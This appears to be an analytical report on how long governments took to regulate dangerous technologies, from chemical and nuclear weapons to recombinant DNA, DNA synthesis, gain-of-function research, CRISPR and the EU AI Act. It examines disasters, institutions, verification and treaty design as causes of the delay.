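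In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994, an American-led team published supporting evidence from the wind direction and the victims' locations.

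Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about unusual outbreaks, but the arrangement had no penalties. They began negotiating inspections in 1995, after Yeltsin's admission and the discovery of Iraq's biological weapons. The United States rejected those talks in 2001.

| Event | Public knew quickly | Cause agreed at the time | Organised group pressing for change | Draft or earlier scheme ready |
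|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including women's clubs | Yes |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | After some months | Yes | Yes, Kefauver and his allies | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Yes | Yes, though not the sender | Yes, mainly security officials | Yes |
| H1N1 influenza, 1977 | No | No | No | No |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | No | No | No |

The three events that led to laws had nearly all of these advantages and the two that did not had none, so comparing them cannot show which advantage mattered most. Public knowledge of the disaster is probably the most basic, because nobody can organise in response to a disaster they have not heard of. Disasters are easier to conceal when the harm is local. The Soviet government could not hide the Chernobyl accident of 1986 for long, because the fallout reached Sweden.

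COVID-19 shows that publicity is not enough to end a governance lag when people dispute the cause of a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues argue, however, that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, since experts had expected one and it unfolded slowly and worldwide.

### Do strong rules need a disaster?

New rules on dangerous technologies do not always follow disasters, although *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars of regulation commonly assert that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The NIH made binding rules on recombinant DNA before anyone had reported an injury. The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on blinding lasers also came without a disaster. Even after a disaster, rules can be slow to arrive. The full ban on chemical weapons came decades after Ypres, and the non-proliferation treaty came decades after Hiroshima.

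Disasters may be the most reliable way to overcome strong opposition from an organised industry or army, but they do not seem to be the only way. Britain regulated private genetic laboratories in 1978 without a disaster, and the US Army gave up its blinding laser after a campaign. American experience gives some support to the view that governments need a disaster before they will impose a law on such opponents, because Congress has never passed a general law on recombinant DNA research or on screening DNA orders, and neither field has had a disaster.

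### Giving the last disaster too much credit

Governments had already begun talks or had a weaker rule before Halabja, the Cuban missile crisis and He Jiankui's announcement. Important rules followed each of these events, and people tend to treat whatever happened shortly before a rule as its cause.

A calculation shows how easily this mistake can arise. Suppose that alarming events happen at random, once every five years on average, and have no influence on legislation. The chance that at least one occurs in the two years before a given law is 1 − e^(−2/5), or about 33 per cent. If historians also count scandals and accidents abroad, there might be one alarming event a year, and the chance rises to 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent. Writers on regulation do define such events broadly. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* alongside the gas leak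 at Bhopal, India.

The tables in Birkland's lecture have this weakness, because they start from earthquake laws and name the event behind each. California has so many earthquakes that almost any law there will follow one. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) looks at the events themselves, both natural disasters and industrial accidents, and finds that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, which is a much weaker result than a new law.

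The evidence that disasters shaped the drug laws goes beyond timing. The sulfanilamide deaths changed the content of the 1938 bill, and senators who were weakening Kefauver's bill in June 1962 voted for a stronger one in August. Few of the other cases have evidence this direct.

### The costs of rules written after a shock

Legislators who act quickly may not yet know what went wrong. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before he could be tried, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins already had authorised access to pathogens, so a law that mainly kept unsuitable outsiders away from them would probably not have stopped him. The government also spent far more on biodefence after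 2001, which gave many more people a reason to work with the same microbes.

A disaster also draws attention to one kind of mistake, since people can see the victims of an unsafe drug but can't identify the patients who died because a good drug came late. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. The amendments also had clear benefits, since a review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 found that about 30 per cent lacked good evidence that they worked.

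The Cato Institute (2024), which generally favours less regulation, points out that the FDA had not approved thalidomide under the looser pre-1962 rules. That is a fair objection to using thalidomide to justify the whole law, but it does not show that the old rules were adequate, because Merrell, the company seeking approval, had legally given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. Doctors now use it to treat another blood cancer, with strict precautions to prevent pregnancy.

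### When the first disaster could be the last

Waiting for a disaster makes sense only if the first one leaves enough people and institutions intact to learn from it. Drug regulators could end the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters by withdrawing the drugs, but nobody can withdraw a contagious virus, and a mirror bacterium might be even harder to contain. The quickest law described here came 22 days after the first announced case. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about 21-fold in that time, and a law on laboratories would not stop it.

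Some technologies may also give no clear warning. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a passage reproduced by AI Safety Fundamentals, note that the world saw what nuclear weapons did to cities before it tried to control the weapons, and that future technologies may not provide such an example in time.

Before a disaster, officials can draft a rule, decide which agency would enforce it, and require laboratories to report accidents and near misses, so that a small failure gets the attention that a large one would. This does not guarantee that a legislature will act before people die, but it removes the delay of drafting a rule after the disaster.

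## Why were some technologies governed quickly and others slowly?

Binding rules came quickly when a government body already had power over the people doing the work and wanted to use that power. Treaties with inspections took much longer, largely because rival governments had to let one another's inspectors in. The quick rules also tended to cover less.

The table gives each lag in years from the first demonstration. A minus sign means the event came before the demonstration, and "open" means the lag has not ended.

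| Technology and first demonstration | First warning | First restraint | First binding rule | First new rule after the demonstration | Full regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, April 1915 | −15.7 | None | −14.6 | 12.8 | 82.0 |
| Nuclear weapons, July 1945 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 24.6 for their spread; open after 81 for existing arsenals |
| Recombinant DNA, October 1972 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 19.0 in the European Community; open after 54 in the United States |
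| DNA synthesis, July 2002 | 0 | 7.3 | 22.8 | 22.8 | Open after 24 |
| Gain-of-function research, September 2011 | −10.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | Open after 15 |
| CRISPR in human embryos, June 2012 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −12.6 | 3.5 | Open after 14 |

The fifth column is there because the Hague Declaration and the Oviedo Convention came before the technologies they covered. It leaves out the peace terms imposed on Germany in 1920 and the 2004 American law on smallpox virus, which are too narrow to compare with the rest.

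Chemical weapons have both the earliest binding rule and the longest wait for a full regime, so the way the lag is measured can reverse the ranking. Four of the six rules in the fifth column took less than four years, and all four were American. The Geneva Protocol, which needed the consent of many governments, took 12.8 years. Part of the gap is therefore explained by the difference between national rules and treaties. Nuclear weapons show the same difference, with 1.0 years for an American law and 24.6 for the NPT. But a rule on DNA synthesis took 22.8 years, even though it also needed only one government.

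### Eight proposed causes

People have offered at least eight reasons why some lags are short. Each fits some of the record, and each has a counterexample.

| Proposed cause of a short lag | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Little military value | Recombinant DNA: no army depended on it | DNA synthesis: no army depended on it either |
| Few actors able to do it | Recombinant DNA: the leading researchers fitted into one hall | Nuclear weapons: one country had them in 1945 |
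| A single funder or supply point | Recombinant DNA: the NIH paid for most of the work | DNA synthesis: about three-quarters of American customers have federal money |
| Easy verification | Nuclear tests in the air, which instruments could detect from abroad | Recombinant DNA: outsiders could not see into a laboratory |
| Good substitutes | CRISPR in embryos: most couples can test embryos instead | Chemical weapons: armies had plenty of other weapons |
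| The people who bear the cost accept it | Recombinant DNA: leading scientists asked for limits | Gain-of-function research: the first funding pause came in 3.1 years despite objections |
| Agreement on the danger | Nuclear weapons: Congress acted within about a year | Chemical weapons: everyone knew that gas kills |
| An existing institution with authority | Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and CRISPR | DNA synthesis: agencies could have added a grant condition in 2006 |

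None of the eight factors guarantees a short lag. An existing institution comes closest to being necessary for a short lag, because each of the four quick American rules came from a body that already controlled the activity. The federal government owned the bomb programme, the NIH and other agencies funded the research, and the FDA had to approve any trial of an edited embryo. But authority alone is not enough, since the funding agencies had it over DNA synthesis for two decades before they used it.

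In *Institutional Drift in International Biotechnology Regulation*, Rabitz (2019) finds that the state of knowledge best explains why international rules on biotechnology have failed to adapt, with interests second and institutions a minor factor. This is compatible with the finding that a body with authority matters most for getting a first rule, because Rabitz asks why existing international rules go out of date.

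Atomic energy's military value gave Congress a reason to bring it under strict control at once, but military value also gave governments a reason to refuse treaties. Trager says that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. The NPT fits this pattern because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their own dominance. The chemical weapons ban fits less well, because the two largest holders gave up their stocks. However, they still had nuclear weapons, so they lost less than the size of the stocks suggests.

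### Why rivals refuse inspections

Two rivals can fail to agree on an arms treaty even when it would leave both better off. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who held back together could keep the same balance of power for less. Inspectors with enough access could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors also see things the treaty does not cover, such as how well a base is defended. Too much access therefore helps the inspectors' government to attack, while too little leaves it unsure whether its rival is cheating.

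This gives three possible outcomes:

- The two sides can make a deal without inspectors if spies and satellites would catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable.
- If spies and satellites are not good enough, the sides can make a deal with inspectors, provided that what the inspectors learn does not tempt their government to attack or to build up its own forces.
- If no level of access both deters cheating and keeps the inspected side safe, there is no deal.

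An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work. Countries A and B are dividing something worth 1 unit a year, and each values a unit next year at 90 per cent of a unit this year, so lasting peace is worth 10 units in total. If they fight, A gets 6, B gets 2 and the war destroys the other 2. B can spend 0.1 units a year on a secret weapon with a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would raise B's share to 7.

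B would then gain 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 2) − 0.1 = 0.8 units from a year of cheating. A can offer B up to the 2 units that war would destroy as a reward for complying. B loses that reward if the weapon succeeds or if A catches the programme first. If A's chance of catching it is *p*, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*) × 2, which exceeds the gain once *p* reaches about 31 per cent.

Inspectors improve A's chance of catching B, but what they discover also raises A's share in a war and lowers B's by the same amount. The 10 units must therefore cover what each side could get by breaking the deal. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2) − 0.1 = 2.6. A could attack next year using what the inspectors had learned, which is worth 0.9 times A's share in a war. This year's 1 unit is added to these amounts because the two sides have already divided it.

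| | Spies only | Inspectors who learn few secrets | Inspectors who learn many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching B in a year | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance needed to deter B | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| A's share in a war | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Units needed to keep both sides in the deal (at most 10) | – | 9.45 | 10.35 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

The inspectors in the last two columns are equally good at catching B. The deal fails in the last column only because the inspectors there also learn too much about other things.

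Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but those places also held secrets about his personal protection, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

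The 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can overcome concerns that inspections will expose secrets. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later designed a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. The same change of mind may explain why the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons in August 1987, though this evidence concerns missiles.

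The theory explains the Biological Weapons Convention less well. Governments signed it without providing for inspections, although a secret germ weapons programme is very hard to detect from abroad. The theory predicts no deal in that situation unless cheating was barely worthwhile. The Soviet Union's violations could be taken to show that there never was a working deal, but the theory would be difficult to disprove if it discounted every treaty that somebody broke. Fear of exposing secrets does help to explain why the convention still has no inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying it because of concerns about proprietary information, so commercial secrets can be an obstacle as well as military ones.

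### When treaties enforce themselves

No world police force makes countries join a treaty or obey it, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better by staying in. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three conditions that it must meet together:

- Enough countries join.
- The countries that join comply.
- The treaty makes them do substantially more than they would have done anyway.

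A treaty can easily achieve one or two of three goals: wide participation, compliance and substantial requirements. Nearly every country joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and complied with it, but it did not require them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required some cuts, but the United States stayed out, and Canada joined but in 2005 was emitting about 30 per cent more than its target allowed.

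Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that might decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat worked because the European Union was willing to carry it out and because neither side wanted to lose the benefits of membership.

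The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also credits its success to the availability of substitutes and to benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries, by enough for some influential states to act alone. Not every treaty can be expected to work as well. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that cooperation among a great many countries lasts only when it adds little to what they would gain without it.

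The Geneva Protocol met Barrett's condition of self-enforcement only between countries that could retaliate with gas, which Ethiopia could not. The NPT did better at attracting members, partly because suppliers could demand inspections in exchange for reactors. Similar reasoning applies to companies, since a DNA supplier that screens its orders may lose customers to one that doesn't, much as factories may move to countries outside a climate treaty. The American policy of November 2026 works somewhat like a trade restriction, because it requires federally funded scientists to buy only from certified suppliers.

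Barrett was writing about greenhouse gases, for which only the world total matters, so a treaty that covers most emissions achieves most of the benefit. A single laboratory outside a treaty on dangerous viruses could still start a pandemic, so such a treaty would need more complete membership.

### Too early or too late

Florian Rabitz's later work, *A theory of international technology regulation*, explains weak international rules by two pressures, one that eases over time and one that grows. When a technology is new, governments do not know what it will do or what it will be worth. The few countries that control most of it expect to benefit and oppose limits, while others worry about the risks or want a share. Agreement gets easier as knowledge improves and the technology spreads, but by then companies, agencies and earlier rules have grown up around it, and governments are reluctant to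 change course.

Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is his example of a technology at the early stage. The United States has avoided international rules that might weaken its companies' patents or burden the companies with risk assessments, while countries with little of the technology have asked for access to it or protection from it. The result has mostly been non-binding guidance.

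Nuclear safety is his example of the late stage. Within about a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to two treaties on reporting accidents and helping afterwards, but neither dealt with preventing them. A 1994 treaty turned existing technical guidance into law but provided only weak checks on compliance.

The early half of the theory fits nuclear weapons well but chemical weapons badly. Control of nuclear weapons was as unequal as it could be in 1945, when only one country had the bomb, and the NPT came after four more had tested one. Several armies had gas by 1918 and its effects were not in doubt, yet the full ban came almost 80 years later. The rules on chemical weapons also changed a great deal, from a ban on use in 1925 to a ban on possession, with inspectors, in 1993.

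The theory's account of the late stage depends on what governments would have agreed to if earlier arrangements had not constrained them, which is hard to check. Weak nuclear safety inspections are consistent with this account, but also with governments disliking inspectors. The theory also describes only a tendency and does not predict how long either stage lasts, so it cannot explain why one lag was 25 years and another 82.

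### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research belong to the same field, and the NIH was the main American funder of both, so neither the field nor the funder can by itself explain why one was governed faster. The first binding rule took almost equally long for each, but a lasting rule took 3.7 years for recombinant DNA and 14.9 for gain-of-function research, where the first rule was only a temporary pause. The contrast is larger when measured from the first warning, after which a binding rule took 2.8 years for recombinant DNA and 13.7 for gain-of-function research.

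This pair counts against four of the proposed causes as explanations of that difference:

- Military value was low in both cases.
- Few laboratories could do the disputed work when each argument began.
- One agency paid for much of it.
- That agency had the authority to attach conditions to its grants.

Disagreement about the danger is harder to rule out, since experts disagreed both times but perhaps not equally.

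In 1974, scientists asked for limits on their own recombinant DNA research, but after 2012 many of the scientists whose virus experiments would be limited wanted to continue them. Containment offered a compromise over recombinant DNA that critics of the ferret experiments would not accept. Scientists could also tell whether they had joined DNA from two organisms, but they had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous.

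The most likely explanation is that the NIH had willing scientists and an acceptable compromise in 1976 and had neither after 2012. Comparing the two cases cannot prove this, because the disputes took place almost 40 years apart and COVID-19 made the second far more partisan. Both cases also involved a single funder, and the effect of that may have depended on what the funder wanted. It helped when the funder wanted rules, and probably delayed them when the funder wanted to protect projects it had chosen.

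### How much can six cases show?

If each of the eight causes is either present or absent, they can combine in 256 ways (2⁸), and the six technologies cover at most six of them. Several different explanations could therefore fit every lag in the table. Some causes also occurred together. Both weapons had military value, and both required agreement between rival governments that no international body could compel, so it is impossible to tell from their long waits which of these causes mattered most.

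Deciding whether a cause is present also takes judgement. Chemical weapons look easy to replace if an army only needs other ways to kill, but much harder to replace if it wants to answer a gas attack in kind. The cases are more useful for disproving simple claims than for measuring how much each cause contributes. DNA synthesis, for example, refutes the claim that a technology with a dominant funder and no military demand always gets a quick rule.

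### Was speed bought with narrow scope?

Mostly, yes. The quick rules usually bound fewer people, demanded less or were easier to withdraw.

| Rule | Years from demonstration | Whom it bound | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | 1.0 | Everyone in the United States | Other countries |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding | 3.1 | Applicants for new federal money | Private work; temporary |
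| US block on embryo trials | 3.5 | Anyone seeking approval for a trial | Laboratory research; needs yearly renewal |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | 3.7 | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors | Companies |
| British rules on genetic manipulation | 5.8 | Public and private laboratories in Britain | Other countries |
| Geneva Protocol | 12.8 | Member states at war with one another | Possession; no inspections |
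| US framework on DNA synthesis | 22.8 | Buyers with federal research money | Private buyers; suppliers certified themselves |
| NPT | 24.6 | Member states | The arsenals of five countries |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 82.0 | Member states | Undeclared weapons |

Negotiators sometimes deliberately narrowed a treaty's scope to reach agreement faster. They left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban and stockpiles out of the Geneva Protocol, and then finished both quickly.

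Waiting does not guarantee a stronger rule. The framework on DNA synthesis took six times as long as the NIH guidelines and left much the same gap in its coverage of private laboratories. A quick rule can also be broad. The Atomic Energy Act was strict and covered the only country that had the bomb, although it made an international agreement harder to reach. Britain's rules on genetic manipulation are a better model. They came only two years after the NIH guidelines and covered private laboratories as well, because ministers could act under an existing law.

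A narrow first rule may also remove the pressure for a broader one. The United States has funding conditions on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and DNA synthesis, but Congress has not passed a general law on any of them. This suggests such an effect, but Congress might have done nothing anyway, and the condition on DNA synthesis is too recent to count for much. The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence against the effect, because governments left chemical weapons out of it and still agreed to ban them fully two decades later.

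## Do lags follow the pace of technology or the pace of institutions?

Neither the pace of technology nor the pace of institutions explains most of the longest lags. Lags have not clearly shortened as technology has spread faster. Formal procedure sets a minimum lag, often a year or two for a national rule and longer for a treaty, but most of the delay in the slow cases came before governments had decided to act.

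### Three hypotheses

Procedure could keep lags about the same length however fast technology moves, because drafting, consultation, votes and ratification take about as long whatever the subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a small example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA must announce a meeting of its outside advisers at least 15 days ahead, which may be why the meeting on the first vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If procedure is the main cause of lags, rules of the same kind should take about as long in 2020 as in 1950.

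A second possibility is that lags shrink as technology speeds up. A technology that spreads quickly puts more people at risk, so officials should notice the danger sooner. Later technologies should then have shorter lags.

Finally, a lag might end only when a focusing event arrives. Most of the lag would then be time spent waiting for that event, and lags would vary widely in length. If such events came at random, once every ten years on average, the wait would be less than about a year for one technology in ten and more than 23 years for another one in ten, even if all were equally dangerous. Wide variation in lags is therefore only weak evidence for any other cause.

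### How long does a regulation take?

An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then issues the final version. Lawyers who complain of "ossification" think that courts, Congress and the White House have made this much slower since the mid-1970s. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the claim against about 2,700 rules from the Interior Department, which manages national parks and other federal land. Up to 1975 the department finished about 90 per cent of its rules within a year of proposing them. From 1976 to 1990 it finished about 65 per cent within a year and took roughly two years to reach 90 per cent. (These figures leave out abandoned proposals, about one in nine in the earlier period and one in eight in the later one.)

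The process slowed, but usually only by months. The department also explained its rules better. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials now had to answer public comments.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objects that an agency may do most of its work before it proposes a rule. He cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules that took an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. From this he infers that most Interior rules took six to eight years in total. His estimate is probably too high, because he applies the ratio of time before the proposal to time after it to rules that spent two years in the later stage, and most Interior rules spent less than one. His better objection is that ossification mainly affects the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes,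 so it would barely show in an average over thousands of routine rules. The first rule on a dangerous technology could easily be one of those high-stakes rules.

Studies of the whole federal government also find that most rules are fairly quick:

- The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an analysis of 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006. Agencies finished most of them well within two years of the proposal.
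- The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months.
- Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports an average of over four years when an agency asks for comments even before making a proposal. Agencies may take that extra step mainly for rules that are already difficult.

Workplace hazards are a closer comparison with dangerous technologies. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a standard after the first public sign of work, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The average was 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. Procedure alone cannot explain the range, since most of the standards went through similar steps. Officials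 and experts blamed procedure, demanding courts and changes in OSHA's priorities.

Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Congress also sped up at least three of the nine by exempting them from some of the usual steps. Deadlines don't always work, though. The White House missed its own deadlines for both of its 2026 biosecurity policies.

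When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing industry standards without the normal rulemaking procedure. OSHA drew on about 200 of them, and skipping the procedure got rules into force quickly. But by 2012 the agency had left the great majority unchanged, despite four decades of new machinery.

A disaster can also make an agency work faster. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, Congress passed a mine safety law the following year. The Interior Department's Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972.

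### How long does a treaty take?

Treaty talks vary widely in length. India and Sri Lanka reached a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days, while the World Trade Organization's Doha round had lasted over a decade when Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* examined 88 regional trade agreements. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) studied 168 negotiations among several countries and found that their length depended partly on whether someone other than a government made the first proposal.

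In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that governments took twice as long to negotiate agreements without a fixed end date as short-term ones. A likely reason is that negotiators bargain harder over terms they may have to live with indefinitely. The two main weapons treaties fit this pattern, since the NPT had an initial term of 25 years and took less time to negotiate than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no end date. However, the dispute over inspections explains the difference in negotiating time much better.

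Ratification then adds a few years. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 50 agreements. The 29 on intellectual property took a median of 3.6 years to enter into force. The other 21 took a median of 1.9 years, even though they typically needed 20 ratifications and the intellectual property agreements needed five. A high threshold does not necessarily seem to make a treaty slow. But medians like these leave out treaties that never entered into force, such as the 1922 agreement on gas and submarines.

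States have not become faster at ratifying weapons treaties. The table gives the number of years from signature, or from adoption for the laser protocol, to entry into force.

| Period | Treaties | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Hague gas declaration 1.1; Geneva Protocol 2.6; Partial Test Ban Treaty 0.2; Outer Space Treaty 0.7; Treaty of Tlatelolco 1.2; NPT 1.7; Biological Weapons Convention 3.0 | 1.2 |
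| Since 1980 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons 2.6; Chemical Weapons Convention 4.3; blinding lasers 2.8; landmines 1.2; ban on nuclear weapons 3.3 | 2.8 |

There is no sign that ratification has sped up across the twelve treaties, though twelve are too few to prove that it has slowed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, is still not in force.

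### The European Union's AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, 3.3 years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. That response time is only part of the governance lag. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers hurried to add rules for systems like it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, takes this as a sign of how hard it is to write careful rules for an accelerating technology.

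The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to choose between job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products that already had their own safety laws. An amending law moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the new dates hold, the duties will begin to apply 6.6 years after the original proposal.

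The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, in July 2026. The same institutions had taken more than three years to pass the act itself. The amendment was shorter, and they had to decide before an approaching deadline. Even so, European procedure evidently allows a law to pass much faster than the original act did when enough governments and members of parliament want it.

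### The conventions after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted one convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and another on assistance afterwards. The first entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the second the following February.

Much of the preparation was done before the accident. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so experts could draft the conventions in about four weeks that summer. Fallout had reached much of Europe, and the Soviet government, which had been slow to admit the accident, had reason to look cooperative. Each convention needed the consent of only three countries to take effect, and a country could consent by signing, without separate ratification.

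The conventions also required little of governments. A government must report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety, but does not have to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. A government that receives a request for help must answer promptly, though it may refuse. Neither convention required anyone to improve a reactor or admit an inspector. The later treaty on reactor safety did not enter into force until October 1996, 10.5 years after the Chernobyl accident.

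About six months may be close to the minimum for a new treaty among many countries, at least when a text is nearly ready and the duties are light. The final talks on the 1963 test ban took only ten days, but they too followed years of earlier work.

### Have lags shortened as technology spread faster?

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates how long 31 technologies took to reach up to 139 countries after their invention. The working paper, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, reports that the average fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match the paper's own table, where the only two technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, with averages of seven and two years.

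The recent figures exaggerate the fall in lags because they leave out countries that have not yet adopted the technology, just as unfinished cases distort governance lags. 4G began in 2009 and the data on it end in 2023, so no recorded lag could be much longer than 14 years. Mobile networks may also be atypical. Solar power and electric cars both date from after 1950, but their lags averaged 56 and 37 years.

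The long-run decline in the lag is probably real, since it appears across two centuries of inventions. It is slower in rich countries, which wrote most of the rules compared here. In those countries, the lag fell by about 0.7 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented, or by roughly half over a century.

Governance lags show no similar decline. The first new rules took 12.8, 1.0, 3.7, 22.8, 3.1 and 3.5 years, listed in the order the technologies were demonstrated, from chemical weapons to CRISPR. Among the 15 possible pairs of these six technologies, the later one got its rule faster in eight and more slowly in seven. The median is 3.7 years for the three technologies from before 2000 and 3.5 years for the three since. If governance lags had fallen as steeply as WIPO's headline figures, the median since 2000 would be about 1.1 years.

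With only six cases, a real trend could easily go undetected. The later technology would need to have the shorter lag in at least 13 of the 15 pairs for the result to be unlikely by chance (a probability below 3 per cent). The six lags also mix a treaty, the Geneva Protocol, with American national rules. Without the treaty, the later technology had the longer lag in six of the ten remaining pairs.

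Full regimes seem to have been established more quickly over time. The NPT took far less time than the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Europe's rules on recombinant DNA took even less. But the three technologies demonstrated since 2000 have no full regime, and the lag for DNA synthesis will exceed the NPT's in early 2027 unless a law is in place by then.

### How much of a lag is procedure?

Another test is to measure how long the rules took once the main political obstacle was gone. For recombinant DNA, the count can start at the Asilomar conference, and for DNA synthesis at President Biden's order of October 2023. For the NPT, it can start when the superpowers had settled their dispute over West Germany, and for chemical weapons when the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections.

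| Rule | Whole lag in years | Years after the main obstacle had gone | Share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | 3.7 | 1.3 | 36% |
| US framework on DNA synthesis | 22.8 | 1.5 | 7% |
| NPT | 24.6 | 3.2 | 13% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 82.0 | 9.7 | 12% |

The last column probably overstates the effect of procedure, because negotiators were still arguing over details in those years. Procedure took up much of the short lag but little of the long ones. Even instant rulemaking would have brought the DNA synthesis framework forward by only a year and a half.

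This counts against the idea that procedure makes lags last a set number of years, but it doesn't show that focusing events determine their length instead. China's nuclear test did speed up the NPT, but none of the other three turning points in the table came straight after a disaster. Biden's order responded to fears about AI, and scientists themselves had asked for the Asilomar meeting.

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions needs a crisis, and he traces the IAEA back to Hiroshima. But the agency opened almost 12 years after the bombing, so a crisis may be necessary for some institutions without determining when governments create them.

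### Is the delay a political choice?

Critics of the pacing problem doubt that law lags because technology moves fast. Chesterman points to climate change, which moves slowly and has fairly clear science behind it, yet governments still struggle to act. He thinks power is the larger obstacle. Technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing particular proposals, and a few of them make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI. In a 2024 United Nations agreement on digital technology, governments made commitments of their own but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Older cases support the view that delay can be a choice. The US Senate left the Geneva Protocol unratified for almost 50 years, even though senators could understand the gases it covered.

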